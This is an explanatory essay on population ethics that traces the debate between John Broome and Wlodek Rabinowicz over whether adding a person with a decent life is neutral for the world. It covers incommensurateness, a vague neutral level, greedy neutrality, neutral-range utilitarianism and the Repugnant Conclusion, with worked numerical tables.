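# Broome and Rabinowicz on whether adding people to the world is neutral

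## The intuition of neutrality and two ways to understand it, 1973 to 2004

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares worlds in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Most moral thinking concerns how much each person in a fixed group gains or loses. But some choices also determine who will ever live, and then we also have to evaluate the existence of the extra people. Many people think that adding a person with a decent life makes the world neither better nor worse, apart from her effects on everybody else. John Broome, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this "the intuition of neutrality". He finds it attractive, but he argued in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that we have to give it up. Wlodek Rabinowicz, a philosopher at Lund, replied in 2009, and their debate continues.

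### The slogan and the cases behind it

The best-known statement of the intuition comes from the philosopher Jan Narveson: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Pummer, in *Adding happy people*, traces the sentence to a 1973 article.

Narveson argued for the intuition before the slogan appeared. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) answered the charge that utilitarians must have as many happy children as they can. He replied that a utilitarian duty is always a duty on somebody's account, so we should ask whose happiness increases when a happy child is born. If the birth has no side effects, nobody else becomes happier. The child doesn't either, because there is no earlier state for the child to be happier than. Narveson imagines a king of "Fervia" who promises his subjects a great rise in the general happiness of the Fervians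 and then annexes a city of blissful Martians. The average goes up, but no Fervian is happier. On Narveson's account, parents who knowingly have a miserable child break a duty not to inflict misery, but a couple who decline to have a happy child break no duty to anyone.

Broome started from ordinary cases. In the first half of *The Value of a Person*, a symposium by Broome and Morton (1994), Broome describes a couple who have no children because they think they would be better off childless, though their child would certainly have a good life. Few people think the couple act wrongly. Few even think the child's good life was a reason to have the child, outweighed by the couple's own interests. There seems to have been no such reason. In *The Welfare Economics of Population*, Broome (1996) adds that economists who put a value on saving a young person's life almost never count the children and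 grandchildren who will exist as a result, and he concludes that they must be relying on the same intuition. The practice certainly fits the intuition, but his inference is a bit quick, since an economist might leave descendants out simply because their value is hard to calculate.

The worry that there are enough people already, and that each new one leaves less for the rest, can't explain why we treat new lives and existing lives so differently. Broome (2005) points out in *Should We Value Population?* that people who already exist also use up resources every year they stay alive, yet we put great effort into keeping them alive.

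Not everyone has the intuition of neutrality. Pummer imagines a button that would create billions of happy people on lush, empty planets without making anyone worse off, and he thinks it would be wrong not to push it. Broome and Rabinowicz both have the intuition and would like to keep it, but they disagree about whether that is possible.

### A claim about worlds

Narveson and the case of the childless couple concern what people ought to do, whereas Broome and Rabinowicz argue about which worlds are better. In Broome's exact version of the intuition, a world with an extra person is neither better nor worse than a world that lacks her and is otherwise the same. A "world" here is a complete history, including everyone who ever lives. Subtracting a person, meaning that she never exists, is therefore neutral too. Killing her does not subtract her, because she has still lived.

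At the end of his paper, Broome leaves open the possibility that a couple might make the world better by having a child and still do nothing wrong by declining. In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick (2014) defends the Procreation Asymmetry, the view that we have strong moral reason not to create a life that would not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be worth living. Broome's arguments don't directly challenge such views. Someone who believes only that nobody is obliged to have children can accept everything he says about the goodness of worlds.

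To state the claim about worlds precisely, we need wellbeing levels, which are numbers for how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. Broome assumes that we can compare differences between levels across people. If four lives have levels of 10, 6, 5 and 3, the gap between the first two is twice the gap between the last two. The scale doesn't determine where zero goes. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, sets zero at a life exactly as good for the person who lives it as never existing, so a life at any positive level is good for that person.

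A mere addition adds people to a world without changing the wellbeing of anyone already in it. This hardly ever happens, since a new person affects at least their parents' wellbeing, but the case is useful because it leaves only the new people's existence to evaluate.

The neutral range is the span of wellbeing levels at which a mere addition makes the world neither better nor worse. Nobody thinks it covers every level, since adding a person whose life is full of suffering makes the world worse. In the moderate form of the intuition, the range has an upper limit. If it runs from 0 to 10, for example, adding someone at 12 improves the world. In the radical form, there is no upper limit, so adding even the most wonderful life does not make the world better. Narveson's slogan, read as a claim about worlds, is radical. Broome's definition allows both forms, and his first argument works against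 both because it requires only that the range contain more than one level.

### Why "neutral" cannot mean "equally good"

The natural way to hear "neither better nor worse" is "equally good". Broome shows that this reading contradicts itself, using two premises.

One of them is the principle of personal good, on which one of two worlds with the same people is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. This principle is weak because it doesn't settle how to trade one person's gain against another's loss, and it applies only when the same people exist in both worlds. As Rabinowicz notes, if a good life is better for its owner than never existing, a version without the same-people restriction would imply that every mere addition of a good life improves the world, which would rule out the intuition of neutrality from the start.

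The other premise is that "equally as good as" is transitive, which means that if one world is equally as good as a second, and the second as a third, the first is equally as good as the third.

Now take a world that contains only Adam and Eve, and consider adding Cain.

| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Cain | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| Cain at 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Cain at 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

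Suppose that levels 1 and 3 both lie in the neutral range, and that neutral means equally good.

1. The world with Cain at 1 is equally as good as the world without him.
2. The world with Cain at 3 is also equally as good as the world without him.
3. By transitivity, the world with Cain at 1 and the world with Cain at 3 are equally good.
4. But those two worlds contain the same three people, and level 3 is better for Cain and no worse for Adam or Eve. By the principle of personal good, the world with Cain at 3 is better.

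Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. Any two different levels would produce the same contradiction; Cullity (2005), in a review of *Weighing Lives*, runs the proof with 10 and 1. So for any starting world, at most one level can be neutral in the sense that adding a person at that level leaves the world equally good. But according to the intuition, many levels are neutral.

One might escape the argument by denying that "better than" is transitive. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that it need not be, because different considerations can matter in different comparisons. Broome replied in 1994 that "better" is the comparative of "good", and comparatives are transitive as a matter of logic. If one world's goodness is at least as great as a second's, and the second's is at least as great as a third's, then the first's must be at least as great as the third's. He allows that judgements of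 betterness can be circular, but says that some of them are then mistaken or not really about betterness.

A more appealing way to avoid the contradiction is to say that Cain's wellbeing matters only if he exists. It doesn't matter whether his parents have him, but if they do, they should see that his life goes well. This is sensible advice for parents, but Broome gave up trying to turn it into a theory of goodness. However the condition is phrased, the theory still ranks Cain at 3 above Cain at 1 and ranks both equal to no Cain at all, which is the same contradiction.

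### Incommensurate worlds

An argument from Broome's 1996 paper narrows the remaining options. Suppose betterness is complete, meaning that of any two worlds either one is better or they are equally good. Adding Cain makes the world worse if his level is dreadful and better if it is superb (unless one holds the radical form). Somewhere in between, barring a sudden jump, the world with him must be exactly as good as the world without him, and the proof above shows that this can happen at only one level. Completeness therefore allows only one neutral level, so anyone who wants a neutral range has to give up completeness.

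The first of the two remaining views understands neutrality as incommensurateness. Two things are incommensurate when neither is better and they are not equally good. Broome's usual example is the student in Jean-Paul Sartre's story who had to choose between staying in France with a mother who needed him and escaping to Britain to join the Free French. Plausibly, neither choice was better. They were not equally good either, because then any small improvement to one, such as a slightly safer crossing, would have made it the better choice.

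On this view, a mere addition at any level in the neutral range yields a world incommensurate with the original. This removes the contradiction because "neither better nor worse than" is not transitive. The world with Cain at 1 and the world with Cain at 3 are both incommensurate with the world without him, but the world with Cain at 3 can still be better than the world with Cain at 1. Adam Morton, in his half of the 1994 symposium, had already said that treating the creation of people this way raises no formal problem if one accepts that some states of affairs are incomparable in value.

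In 1996 Broome thought that a theory along these lines offered the best hope. It ranked one world above another only if that ranking held for every level in a band of levels. Even then he suspected that this was cheating, since it avoided the contradiction by calling worlds "not ranked" without explaining what that meant. By 2004 he had rejected the incommensurate reading. He argued that nothing explains why mere additions should be incommensurate, that vagueness at the edges of the range rules out incommensurateness in the middle, and, most seriously, that neutrality of this sort can cancel out gains and losses to other people. Rabinowicz accepts and defends the reading.

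### One neutral level, and no saying where

Broome's own view keeps a single neutral level, the one wellbeing level at which an added life leaves the world equally good. Broome (2004), in *The Neutral Level for Existence*, a chapter of *Weighing Lives*, derives it from assumptions made earlier in the book. Call the level *v*. The value of a world is then

value = Σ (wᵢ − v),

where the sum runs over everyone who ever exists in that world and wᵢ is person i's wellbeing level. People above *v* add to the value of the world by the amount they exceed it, and people below *v* subtract from it. A mere addition at level *w* changes the total by exactly *w* − *v*, whoever else is around.

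The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson had proposed the same formula in 1984, with a precise "critical level" in place of *v*, and in 1996 Broome thought it indefensible. He argued that if the level is low, existing people should accept some sacrifice merely to bring another person into the world, and if it is high, they should accept sacrifices to *prevent* the existence of someone whose life would be modestly good. Both conclusions conflict with the intuition. In 2004 he endorsed the formula with one amendment, that the value of *v* is vague.

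The amendment needs a theory of vagueness, and Broome uses one built on sharpenings. A sharpening is one admissible way of making a vague word precise. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome explains the idea by comparing a reddish orange with colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange and the purple definitely isn't, but some colours in between are borderline. Each sharpening of "redder" sets an exact boundary somewhere among the borderline colours. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, definitely false if false on every one, and indeterminate if true on some and false on others.

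When we compare worlds, the vague word is "better", and each sharpening of it fixes one value of *v*. Suppose the admissible values run from 1 to 3. Here are the totals for Adam at 3 and Eve at 4, with Cain absent or added at various levels.

| World | Total if v = 1 | Total if v = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No Cain | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Cain at 0 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Cain at 2 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
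| Cain at 4 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Adding Cain at 0 lowers the total on both sharpenings, and on every one in between, so it definitely makes the world worse. Adding him at 4 definitely makes it better. Adding him at 2 raises the total from 5 to 6 if *v* is 1 but lowers it from 1 to 0 if *v* is 3, so it is indeterminate whether the world with Cain at 2 is better than the world without him.

In practice this can look very much like a neutral range. At levels from 1 to 3 in the example, nobody can truly say that adding a person definitely improves or definitely worsens the world. Broome (2000), in *Cost-benefit analysis and population*, had already suggested that the span of such levels might be wide, and that this goes some way towards restoring the belief that changes in population are generally neutral.

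The two views still disagree about level 2. If worlds with and without Cain are incommensurate there, adding him definitely makes the world neither better nor worse, and definitely does not leave it equally good. On Broome's theory, it is definitely true that adding him makes the world better, makes it worse, or leaves it equally good, because one of the three holds on each sharpening of "better", but it is indeterminate which. Likewise, there is definitely exactly one neutral level, although no particular level is definitely neutral. The intuition that there are many neutral levels is therefore false on every sharpening.

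## Broome's three objections and Rabinowicz's replies, 2004 to 2009

Broome's main objection to the incommensurate reading is that it makes neutrality "greedy", meaning that an added life can cancel a gain or loss to other people. Rabinowicz agrees that it does but doesn't think this is a fault.

### Greedy neutrality

Consider four worlds, and suppose that levels 1 and 3 both lie in the neutral range.

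| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | does not exist |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 3 | does not exist |

The incommensurate reading implies that A and C are incommensurate, although Eve is worse off in C:

1. B is A with Cain added at level 1. This is a mere addition in the neutral range, so A and B are incommensurate.
2. C is better than B. The same three people live in both, and Cain gains 2 while Eve loses only 1. Wellbeing is also more equal in C.
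3. So A is neither better than C nor equally as good as C. Otherwise A would be better than B, contrary to step 1.
4. A is better than D by the principle of personal good, since Eve has 4 instead of 3 and Adam has the same.
5. C is D with Cain added at level 3, so C and D are incommensurate.
6. So C is not better than A. Otherwise C would be better than D, contrary to step 5.

Broome thinks this is the wrong result. Moving from A to C lowers Eve's wellbeing, which is bad, and adds Cain at level 3, which is neutral. A bad thing and a neutral thing together should be bad, so C should be worse than A. Instead, adding Cain cancels Eve's loss. Adding a person can also cancel a gain. In another of Rabinowicz's examples, Adam starts at 3 and Eve at 1. Eve then rises to 2, and Cain is added at 1. By a parallel argument, the new world is incommensurate with the old one, even though Eve has gained.

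With enough extra people, neutrality can cancel very large losses. Suppose one world contains only Adam, at 30, and Eve, at 40, while another contains both of them at 3 and a hundred more people, also at 3. The argument implies that these worlds are incommensurate too. Rabinowicz admits that it is less compelling here, because step 2 becomes controversial. That step requires that everyone having 3 is better than Adam having 30, Eve 40 and the other hundred people 1 each. The hundred gain 200 in total and Adam and Eve lose only 64, but each of the hundred gains just 2, while Adam loses 27 and Eve loses 37.

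Rabinowicz replies that "neutral" is ambiguous. In the stronger sense, adding something neutral leaves the value of the world exactly as it was. If we add something neutral in this sense to something bad, the result should still be bad, unless the combination has some value of its own. In the weaker sense, something is neutral if it makes the world neither better nor worse when added alone. Cain's existence is neutral only in the weaker sense, since the worlds with and without him are incommensurate and not equally good. We have no reason to expect that something neutral in this sense can't offset a loss. Similarly, a slightly more dangerous crossing would make leaving a worse option for Sartre's student, but leaving would probably still be incommensurate with staying.

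Rabinowicz calls the more demanding property strong neutrality. An addition to a world is strongly neutral if it never changes whether that world is better than, worse than or equally as good as another. In the example, D is worse than A, but adding Cain to D gives C, which isn't worse than A. So adding Cain is neutral but not strongly neutral. Rabinowicz rejects strong neutrality and notes that Broome rejects it too. He concludes that the greediness objection doesn't count against the intuition he is defending, which is only that mere additions at many levels make the world neither better nor worse.

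He could hardly have kept strong neutrality. Every world is exactly as good as itself, so a strongly neutral addition would have to produce a world equally as good as the original, and the proof against equal goodness allows that at only one level. Requiring only that the addition preserve "better" and "worse" does not help either. Since D is worse than A, C would then have to be worse than A. But C is better than B, so A would be better than B, and level 1 would not be neutral. Anyone who thinks that levels 1 and 3 are both neutral, and that C is better than B, therefore has to accept some greediness.

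Greedy neutrality gives up what Broome thought made the intuition appealing, the idea that adding a person has no value "that counts against other values". This matters in the cases he started from. Suppose A is the world where a couple stay childless and C is the world where they have Cain, which leaves Eve somewhat worse off. Greedy neutrality still implies that staying childless doesn't make the world worse, but it also implies that Eve's loss doesn't make C worse. Many people with the intuition would reject the second implication, because they think Cain's good life gives no reason to have him.

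Rabinowicz's reply preserves the claim that mere additions are neutral, but it doesn't justify economists in leaving descendants out of their calculations. Suppose saving Eve's life raises her lifetime wellbeing from 1 to 2, and she then has a child, Cain, at level 1. The numbers are the same as in the example where Cain cancels a gain. An economist who ignores Cain will call the rescue an improvement, but under greedy neutrality it isn't one.

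Broome thinks this is enough to refute the intuition. In *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Qizilbash reports that Broome's later work makes freedom from greediness part of the intuition, and that for Broome refuting a part refutes the whole. Qizilbash replies that this goes beyond the core intuition, which concerns only mere additions. Broome and Qizilbash agree that the non-greedy version fails, but not on whether the remaining claim still counts as the intuition of neutrality.

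Rabinowicz also points out that Broome's vague neutral level is just as greedy. If the neutral level is 1, A has a total of 5 and C has 6, so C is better. If it is 3, A has 1 and C has 0, so A is better. When both levels are admissible, it is indeterminate which world is better, and again Eve's loss doesn't make C definitely worse. The same happens in the example with a hundred extra people, where the totals are 68 without them and 204 with them if the neutral level is 1, but 64 and 0 if it is 3.

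Broome concedes this, but replies that he never offered vagueness as an interpretation of neutrality, so its greediness doesn't conflict with what he means by "neutral". That's fair, but it leaves his theory no better at protecting Eve. He also concedes that the two theories differ little in practice, since knowing how to choose is just as hard when the comparison is indeterminate as when the options are incommensurate.

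### Why mere additions should be incommensurate

Broome also objects that the incommensurate reading is ad hoc. Sartre's student has to choose between patriotism and love for his mother, and it is easy to see why such different values might not be comparable. Mere additions don't seem to involve such a clash. Whatever value people have, a world with Cain has more of it than a world without him. Broome thinks that, without further explanation, calling the two worlds incommensurate "seems a fudge".

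Rabinowicz answers with a general theory of value, the fitting-attitudes analysis, on which something is valuable if it is fitting to have a favourable attitude towards it. Applied to comparisons, this means that one thing is better than another if and only if we ought to prefer it, and two things are equally good if and only if we ought to be indifferent between them. But sometimes we are permitted to prefer either one. The two things are then on a par, a term he takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Things on a par are incommensurate, because we have no obligation to prefer one of them or to be indifferent. This definition doesn't require a clash of values.

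To turn this into a theory about populations, Rabinowicz has to settle which preferences among worlds are permissible. He takes the neutral range as given and permits people to adopt any level in it as a benchmark. Someone who adopts the benchmark *w* ranks worlds by Broome's formula, with *w* in place of the neutral level. More cautious people may adopt an interval of benchmarks and prefer one world to another only if its total is higher on every benchmark in the interval, so they will have no preference at all between some worlds.

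One world is then better than another if and only if every permissible ranking puts it higher, that is, if its total is higher when measured from every level in the neutral range. Rabinowicz calls this theory neutral-range utilitarianism. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson had published a formally identical theory in 1996, but they did not interpret the benchmarks as permissible preferences.

Here are the totals for the four worlds if the neutral range runs from 0 to 4.

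| World | Benchmark 0 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 4) | 7 | 3 | −1 |
| B (3, 4, 1) | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| C (3, 3, 3) | 9 | 3 | −3 |
| D (3, 3) | 6 | 2 | −2 |

In general, A's total is 7 − 2*w* and C's is 9 − 3*w*, so A is ahead by *w* − 2. People prefer A if their benchmark is above 2, prefer C if it is below 2, and are indifferent if it is exactly 2. All of these preferences are permissible, so A and C are on a par. The table also confirms the rest of the greediness argument. On every benchmark, C has a higher total than B and A has a higher total than D, but the order of A and B depends on the benchmark, as does the order of C and D. Greedy neutrality is therefore consistent, though it may be unattractive.

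Broome would use the same columns to represent different sharpenings of "better". Rabinowicz prefers his own reading because he finds Broome's "counter-intuitively dogmatic". If there is only one neutral level, then on the fitting-attitudes analysis only one ranking of worlds is permissible, even if it is indeterminate which one. But suppose one person favours adding people whose lives are above level 1, while another sets the threshold at 3. Rabinowicz sees no reason why both rankings can't be permissible.

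Broome responded in *Reply to Rabinowicz* (2009). In a passage Qizilbash quotes, he allows that "in matters of taste, opposite preferences are permissible" but finds this implausible for preferences about the moral value of the world. Qizilbash defends Rabinowicz by suggesting that public morality may require some preferences and leave others open, including preferences about mere additions. This may be right, but Broome denies roughly this claim.

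Qizilbash raises the more awkward question of why either preference should be permissible in cases of mere addition. Rabinowicz's construction shows that worlds can be incommensurate without a clash of values, but it doesn't answer this question, because he assumes the neutral range from the start. It therefore gives someone who doubts that there is a range of acceptable thresholds no reason to believe in one.

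In Qizilbash's version of the parity view, parity is rough equality. An excellent French meal and an excellent Italian meal might be roughly equal, so that a slight improvement to the French meal doesn't make it better than the Italian one, but any significant improvement does. Even if pleasure is the only value at stake, the comparison may still be rough because the meals provide it in such different ways. Likewise, adding someone with a merely satisfactory life might leave the world roughly as good as before, while adding a flourishing person makes it better and adding a miserable one makes it worse.

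Broome objected in 2007 that this makes the neutral range too narrow. If any significant improvement in Cain's life makes it better to add him, the range can't contain two significantly different levels, and most people think it does. Qizilbash answers that a big improvement for Cain needn't be a big improvement to the world, so the range might still be wide. Broome also doubted that rough comparisons are natural when only one value is involved. If we value two glasses of lemonade only for pleasure, we would more naturally call them equally good than incommensurate. Qizilbash thinks comparisons within a single value can still be complex, but he concedes that it would be ad hoc to find parity among populations only in cases of mere addition.

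On this view one might also try to limit greediness. In *The Parity View and Intuitions of Neutrality*, Qizilbash (2007) argued that parity may fit Broome's intuitions at least as well as vagueness does, and tentatively suggested that adding people on a par with the status quo can't justify any significant sacrifice of other values. Broome replied that some of his examples, such as global warming, do involve significant sacrifices. Qizilbash now doubts that his view should extend beyond mere additions. That avoids the objection, but the view then applies to almost no real decisions, since real additions affect other people.

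### Vagueness at the edge of the range

Broome's remaining objection starts from the claim that a neutral range would surely have a vague upper edge. Suppose adding Cain at level 5 is definitely neutral, but at level 10 it is indeterminate whether adding him is neutral or makes the world better. Adding him at 10 definitely doesn't make the world worse, because on every sharpening, adding him at 5 doesn't make it worse, and the world with Cain at 10 is better than the world with Cain at 5. So it is indeterminate whether the world with Cain at 10 is better than the world without him, but the world without him is definitely not better.

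Broome thought this was impossible. He held that indeterminacy in comparisons is symmetric, so that if it is indeterminate whether *x* is better than *y*, it must also be indeterminate whether *y* is better than *x*. This is equivalent to what he calls the collapsing principle:

> If *y* is definitely not better than *x*, but *x* is not definitely not better than *y*, then *x* is definitely better than *y*.

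The principle has some intuitive appeal. If *x* has a claim to be better and *y* definitely has none, *x* seems to be ahead, and that seems enough to make it better. But if the principle is true, a vague upper edge can't coexist with a level that is definitely neutral. Since the edge is surely vague, Broome concluded that no level is definitely neutral. Rabinowicz notes that this only excludes *definite* incommensurateness, so it could still be indeterminate whether two worlds are incommensurate.

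Erik Carlson's *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) challenged the principle with a counterexample. Two philosophers are equally good in every relevant respect, except that one has more rhetorical skill. It may be indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher, but it definitely doesn't make anyone a worse one. If so, it is indeterminate whether the more eloquent philosopher is better than the other, but the other definitely isn't better. Rabinowicz thinks mere additions near the upper edge have the same structure. The two worlds differ only in Cain's existence, which definitely doesn't make the world worse but might make it better.

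Broome acknowledged the strength of Carlson's criticism in a footnote he added to *Weighing Lives* as the book went to press. By 2009 he was less accommodating. In a passage from *Reply to Rabinowicz* that Elson quotes in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, Broome answers that Carlson assumes this sort of indefiniteness is possible without demonstrating it. Elson calls this a strategy of "intransigence". The position is consistent, but accepting it means trusting a rather abstract principle over a fairly ordinary judgement about philosophers.

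Elson found a counterexample that is harder to reject. In it, one set of men is "settaller" than another if it contains more tall men. A set of ten tall men is definitely not settaller than a set of ten tall men and one borderline-tall man, and it is indeterminate whether the larger set is settaller than the smaller. By the collapsing principle, the larger set is definitely settaller, so the borderline-tall man must be tall. But if we compare the larger set with a set of eleven tall men, the same reasoning implies that he is *not* tall. So if there are any borderline-tall men, the collapsing principle leads to a contradiction.

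In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome accepts that the collapsing principle isn't true in every case. He finds Elson's counterexamples convincing and describes others, including Carlson's, as less watertight but still effective. He thinks the principle may hold in common cases, so it still gives him some evidence, but it can no longer rule out a definitely neutral level by itself. Rabinowicz can therefore allow the neutral range to have vague edges, so that some preferences are definitely permissible and it is indeterminate whether others are. In *Incommensurability and vagueness* (2009), Rabinowicz likewise adds vagueness to his general model of value relations.

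Broome still believes that all incommensurateness in betterness is vagueness, but he now relies more on other arguments, including one about gradation. As an option improves within the incommensurate zone, it should get closer to being better than the fixed alternative. Vagueness explains this, because the option is better on more and more sharpenings. In a zone of definite incommensurateness, every option seems to have the same standing, since each is definitely not better and definitely not worse. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive, and Rabinowicz seems to have a good reply in the case of populations. If the neutral range runs from 0 to 4, adding Cain at level 1 is preferred only on benchmarks below 1, while adding him at level 3 is preferred on all benchmarks below 3. So more of the permissible preferences favour adding him as his level rises, which also gives a gradation.

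Broome's other argument is about sequences of choices. Sartre's student turns down a fairly safe journey to Britain and stays with his mother, but the next day he accepts a more dangerous journey. He ends up with an option that is definitely worse than the one he turned down. Similarly, a couple with a frozen embryo might decline to have Cain when his life would be at level 3, but have him a year later, when his life would be at level 1. If both levels are neutral and betterness settles what they ought to do, neither choice was wrong.

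On Broome's theory, with a neutral level somewhere from 1 to 3, definitely at least one of the choices was wrong. On every sharpening of the neutral level, either having Cain at 3 was better than not having him, or not having him was better than having him at 1. But it may be indeterminate which choice was wrong.

Broome reports Rabinowicz as answering that the student's preferences can be permissible one at a time but not together, because together they form a cycle. The same would apply to the couple, who would prefer no Cain to Cain at 3, Cain at 1 to no Cain, and Cain at 3 to Cain at 1. Broome replies that people can permissibly change their preferences between choices. This gives him some reason to prefer vagueness, but only if we think that at least one of the couple's choices must have been wrong. Someone could instead say that two choices, each permissible, led the couple to a worse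 outcome than they might have had.

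## Neutral for the world and neutral for the person, 2009 to the present

Rabinowicz thinks the main problem with the intuition of neutrality is a gap between what is good for a person and what is good for the world, which Broome's objections don't address. Rabinowicz (2022) tries to close this gap in *Getting Personal*, a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*. Bowman and Berndt Rasmussen (2020) published an earlier version of the chapter as a working paper in *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*.

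Suppose again that level 0 is as good for a person as never existing, and that the neutral range runs from 0 to 4. Someone at level 3 then has a life worth living, but adding her doesn't make the world better. Some people hold the intuition for this very reason. But it conflicts with a basic claim of welfarism, that whatever is good for a person is to that extent good for the world. The conflict can be greater on Broome's theory. If the neutral level is 2, adding someone at level 1 makes the world worse, even though her life is good for her. Making the neutral level vague makes this result less definite but doesn't remove it.

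### The Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions

The gap matters most in large populations. Total utilitarianism ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that it implies the Repugnant Conclusion: for any world in which everyone has an excellent life, a world in which everyone's life is barely worth living is better if it has enough people.

We can avoid this by placing a single neutral level well above zero, so that barely good lives subtract from the total. But then we get the Sadistic Conclusion: for any world in which everyone has a terrible life, there is a *worse* world in which everyone's life is worth living.

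Neutral-range utilitarianism avoids both. Under this view, one world is better than another only if it has the higher total on every benchmark in the neutral range. Here are three worlds, with their totals at each end of a range from 0 to 4.

| World | Benchmark 0 | Benchmark 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Happy: 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 960 |
| Drab: 2,000 people at 1 | 2,000 | −6,000 |
| Terrible: 10 people at −100 | −1,000 | −1,040 |

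If 0 is the only benchmark, Drab is better than Happy, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. If 4 is the only benchmark, Drab is worse than Terrible, which is the Sadistic Conclusion. When both benchmarks are permissible, neither result follows. Adding more people at level 1 can't make Drab better than Happy, because each added person lowers Drab's total on benchmark 4. It also can't make Drab worse than Terrible, because each added person raises Drab's total on benchmark 0.

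But Drab is on a par with both other worlds. The theory therefore implies the Weak Repugnant Conclusion, which replaces "better" in the original with "not worse", and the Weak Sadistic Conclusion, which replaces "worse" with "not better". Rabinowicz finds the first hard to accept but less outrageous than the original. He calls the second "highly implausible" and says it might be reason enough to look for another theory. This seems right, since 2,000 people with lives worth living ought to be better than ten people in misery.

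### The personal neutral range

Rabinowicz's remedy is to change which lives count as neutral. The personal neutral range is the span of wellbeing levels at which a life is neither better nor worse for the person living it than never existing. Rabinowicz suggested in 2009 that this range might be the same as the neutral range for worlds, and he developed the idea in *Getting Personal*. On this proposal, adding a person makes the world better if her life is good for her and worse if it is bad for her, and can be neutral for the world only if her life is neither.

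The proposal requires us to compare a life with never existing, and Broome once argued that this comparison makes no sense. If it is better for John to live than never to have lived, it seems that never living would have been worse for him. But if he had never lived, there would have been no John for it to be worse for.

Rabinowicz denies that the second claim follows from the first. "Better for" relates three things: John, the state of affairs in which he has his life, and the state of affairs in which he never exists. A relation can hold only if all the things it relates exist. John exists, and a state of affairs is an abstract object, which can exist without being the case. So the relation can hold in the actual world, although it couldn't have held if John had never existed. By *Weighing Lives*, Broome had allowed that such comparisons might make sense after all. Krister Bykvist, whose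 paper appears in the same volume of working papers, still rejects this approach because he thinks it rests on a misunderstanding of what it means for an abstract state of affairs to have value.

Rabinowicz explains the comparison with the same analysis he used for worlds. One thing is better for John than another if everyone who cares for John ought to prefer it for his sake. Most lives contain both good and bad things, and people who care for John may weigh these differently. For some lives, they may permissibly prefer, for his sake, either that he has that life or that he never exists. Such a life is on a par with never existing.

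The range must contain several levels. As in the argument about Cain, none of them can be exactly as good as never existing. If one were, any higher level in the range would be good and any lower one bad. They must therefore all be incommensurate with never existing. So the wellbeing scale no longer has one natural zero, and anyone who picks a benchmark is in effect choosing which neutral life to treat as zero.

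This closes the gap and lets Rabinowicz stop restricting the principle of personal good to worlds with the same people, since merely adding someone in the neutral range is no longer better for that person. It also removes the Weak Sadistic Conclusion. If the personal neutral range runs from 0 to 4, good lives are above 4 and bad lives are below 0, so a world of good lives has a positive total on every benchmark and a world of bad lives has a negative one.

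But the new reading loses much of the original intuition. Broome's childless couple could have had a child with a good life, and on this reading, having that child would have made the world better if it didn't affect anyone else. Rabinowicz could reply that the personal neutral range is wide and includes many ordinary lives. He would then have to say that those lives are not better for the people living them than never existing, which most of those people would probably dispute.

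Greediness also gets worse. In the earlier example, Cain's existence cancelled Eve's loss, but Cain had a good life. Now his existence can cancel her loss even if his life isn't good for him. Rabinowicz is inclined to accept this as a consequence of having a neutral range.

The Repugnant Conclusion also returns. A thousand people at level 5, just above the range, have a total of 5,000 on benchmark 0 and 1,000 on benchmark 4. Their total is higher than Happy's on both benchmarks and on every one in between. In 2009 Rabinowicz thought this version was fairly harmless. He thought the original conclusion was repugnant because barely good lives were only slightly better than bad ones, whereas now the whole neutral range separates them. Parfit's drab lives of "muzak and potatoes" would plausibly fall inside that range, and barely good lives would be considerably better.

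### A life spent in a coma

By the time of *Getting Personal*, Rabinowicz thought this diagnosis might have been premature. It relied on the assumption that lives can be ranked in a single order from worst to best. The distinction between two sorts of neutral life shows why that assumption might fail. A strictly neutral life is exactly as good for its owner as never existing, while a weakly neutral life is incommensurate with never existing.

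Suppose a life spent entirely in a coma is strictly neutral. If we add one very short conscious period with a moderate pleasure, the life is slightly better than the coma, so it is better than never existing, and therefore good. If we add a brief moderate pain instead, the life is bad. The good life is only slightly better than the bad one, although a wide neutral range was supposed to make any good life much better than any bad one.

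This is possible because a strictly neutral life is incommensurate with every weakly neutral life. It can't be better or worse than any of them, since that would make them bad or good, and it can't be equally good. Rabinowicz thinks we should accept incommensurate lives anyway, because one life can be better than another in some respects and worse in others, and there is more than one permissible way to weigh those respects.

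He therefore gives each life a number on every permissible scale, then adds up the numbers for all the lives in a world, one scale at a time. With two scales and invented numbers, the four kinds of life might look like this.

| Life | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 100 | 96 |
| Weakly neutral | 2 | −2 |
| Coma | 0 | 0 |
| Coma with a brief pleasure | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Ten excellent lives total 1,000 on the first scale and 960 on the second. Two hundred thousand lives in a coma with a brief pleasure total 2,000 on both, so they make the better world, and the Repugnant Conclusion remains as repugnant as before. A good life also need not be better than a neutral one, since the life with the brief pleasure scores lower than the weakly neutral life on the first scale and higher on the second.

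In private correspondence that Rabinowicz reports in a footnote, Broome suggested that the problem arises whenever one of two very similar lives is better than non-existence and the other is worse. The lives only need to be close to neutral, and neither has to be strictly neutral. Rabinowicz says that Broome's comments led him to modify some of his conclusions.

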